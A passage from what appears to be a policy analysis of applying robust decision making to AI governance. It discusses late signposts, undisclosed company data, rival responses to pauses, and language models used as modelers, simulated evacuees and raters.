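An adaptive policy for AI could fail because its signpost appears too late. Between yearly reviews, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow nearly fourfold at METR's slowest rate and about 17-fold at its fastest. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Earlier triggers would also help, but they cause more false alarms, and Mengesha warns that false alarms lead to pressure for weaker standards. An analyst can treat the delay in noticing a signpost as an uncertain factor and find the longest delay a policy can tolerate. If the policy fails even with no delay, its safeguards have to be in place before the signpost appears.

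Some signposts may also stay secret. AI companies can best see how far they have automated their own research, but Sarma and colleagues write that they may not want to share such figures, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. The RAND team suggests voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by governments. Analysts could help make the case for disclosure by simulating a policy with and without the hidden figures. If the policy fails in many more futures without them, regulators have a specific reason to ask for them.

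The reactions of other actors are a harder problem because a rival may respond to a pause, whereas rainfall does not depend on a water plan. In the pause example, if the rival always paused when the leader did, the original promise would reduce exposure to zero in all 25 futures and beat both alternatives on every measure in the table. The revised promise would still leave 12 months of exposure in the ten futures with a short lead. If the rival instead used the pause to catch up 3 months sooner, pausing would help only when the lead was more than 3 months longer than the delay.

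Rivals may also wait for each other, because if every company will pause only after the others verifiably have, none will pause. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contributed money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for the catastrophe, even among those who wanted to cooperate. A registry could help companies form expectations about one another, and bonds would make the filed plans more credible. An analyst can also model rivals' behavior with several different rules. But a company could study a public model and exploit a move that the analyst had overlooked, so good results against simulated rivals may not hold against real ones.

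Policy institutes that share a base model would save work but might all make the same mistake. Planners who work independently usually overlook different things, so one may be prepared for a problem that another missed. A single faulty model spoiled RAND's first study of the renewable energy requirement. Institutes could reduce this risk by building small models separately and running the same policies through each, though this would take more work than adapting a shared model.

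It is also unclear who would use the results. The Inland Empire's water agency could revise its own plan, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no British government body is responsible for working out, across departments, what the state would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. Companies also have reasons to avoid the exercise. According to Mengesha, robust policies benefit society as a whole but burden the companies that slow down or keep resources in reserve, and precise triggers limit companies' freedom to negotiate with regulators and competitors.

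Sarma and colleagues suggest one reason to expect more demand. They write that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome. RDM could address this problem because it compares outcomes under different decisions, though it would not change the companies' incentives. An outside institute could test a published promise without the company's help, but it would have to guess how the company assesses its own lead.

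### Language models as modelers and as simulated people

Language models may reduce the work such studies take. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant plain descriptions of two planning problems: the shallow lake, and how a wind-power producer should bid in an electricity market. They guided it through identifying the goals, policies and uncertainties, combining different people's perspectives, and writing a simulation that runs in EMA Workbench. After a few rounds of checking and correction, they had acceptable models of both problems.

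The lake is an easy test, because a standard version of the code is public and the language model may have learned it in training. The researchers added the electricity problem partly for this reason, since earlier studies had modeled it in different ways. Both problems had existing descriptions to check the results against. Delegation to AI has no agreed model, so an error could be harder to spot. Even so, quick drafts would make it easier to explore structural uncertainty. An analyst who tried three equations for training in the small delegation model could try thirty. But equations drafted by the same language model may leave out the same things, so the thirty versions could be less varied than they look.

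Other researchers use language models to play the people in a simulation. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,278 people leaving a university graduation ceremony during an emergency. A small language model chooses each person's destination and gives a reason, and ordinary code then moves them through the crowd. Planners can change an announcement or close an exit during a run, and ask a simulated person why they went the wrong way.

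Five emergency professionals tried the system on three evacuation scenarios and found weaknesses in their plans that they had not recognized. This shows that the simulation can help planners question their assumptions, but not that a real crowd would behave as the simulated one did. Li and colleagues write that they have not validated the system beyond this one setting, and that simulations of this kind are harder to validate than conventional ones.

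Chen (2026) argues in *Human-Simulation Interaction* that greater accuracy alone would not make such simulations trustworthy for policy. Building on Bankes's distinction between exploring and predicting, Chen suggests that simulations made of conversations encourage policymakers to describe a situation and judge whether the convincing story they receive seems right, instead of varying the conditions to see which ones matter. Language models also favor likely outputs, while an ensemble needs unlikely futures as well. Chen offers no experimental evidence, and the five professionals who used WhatIf did compare different versions of events. A well-designed interface may therefore prevent the problem, though five users are too few to tell.

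Mengesha and colleagues also tried language models in a third role, as raters for their matrix of scenarios and capabilities. Filling the matrix would take thousands of judgments, more than a small group of experts could make. They say researchers must first check the models' ratings against experts' ratings.

Simulations of loss of control would be even harder to validate. Researchers can compare a simulated evacuation with a drill, and Chen describes a project that built simulated people from interviews with 1,000 individuals and checked whether they predicted the interviewees' survey answers. But there is no comparable record of officials who have delegated most of their decisions for ten years. Simulated officials would also keep the competence of the language model that simulates them, unless the analyst made them lose it. The analyst would therefore need equations for how people lose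 and regain skill, and a language model cannot confirm that those equations are right.
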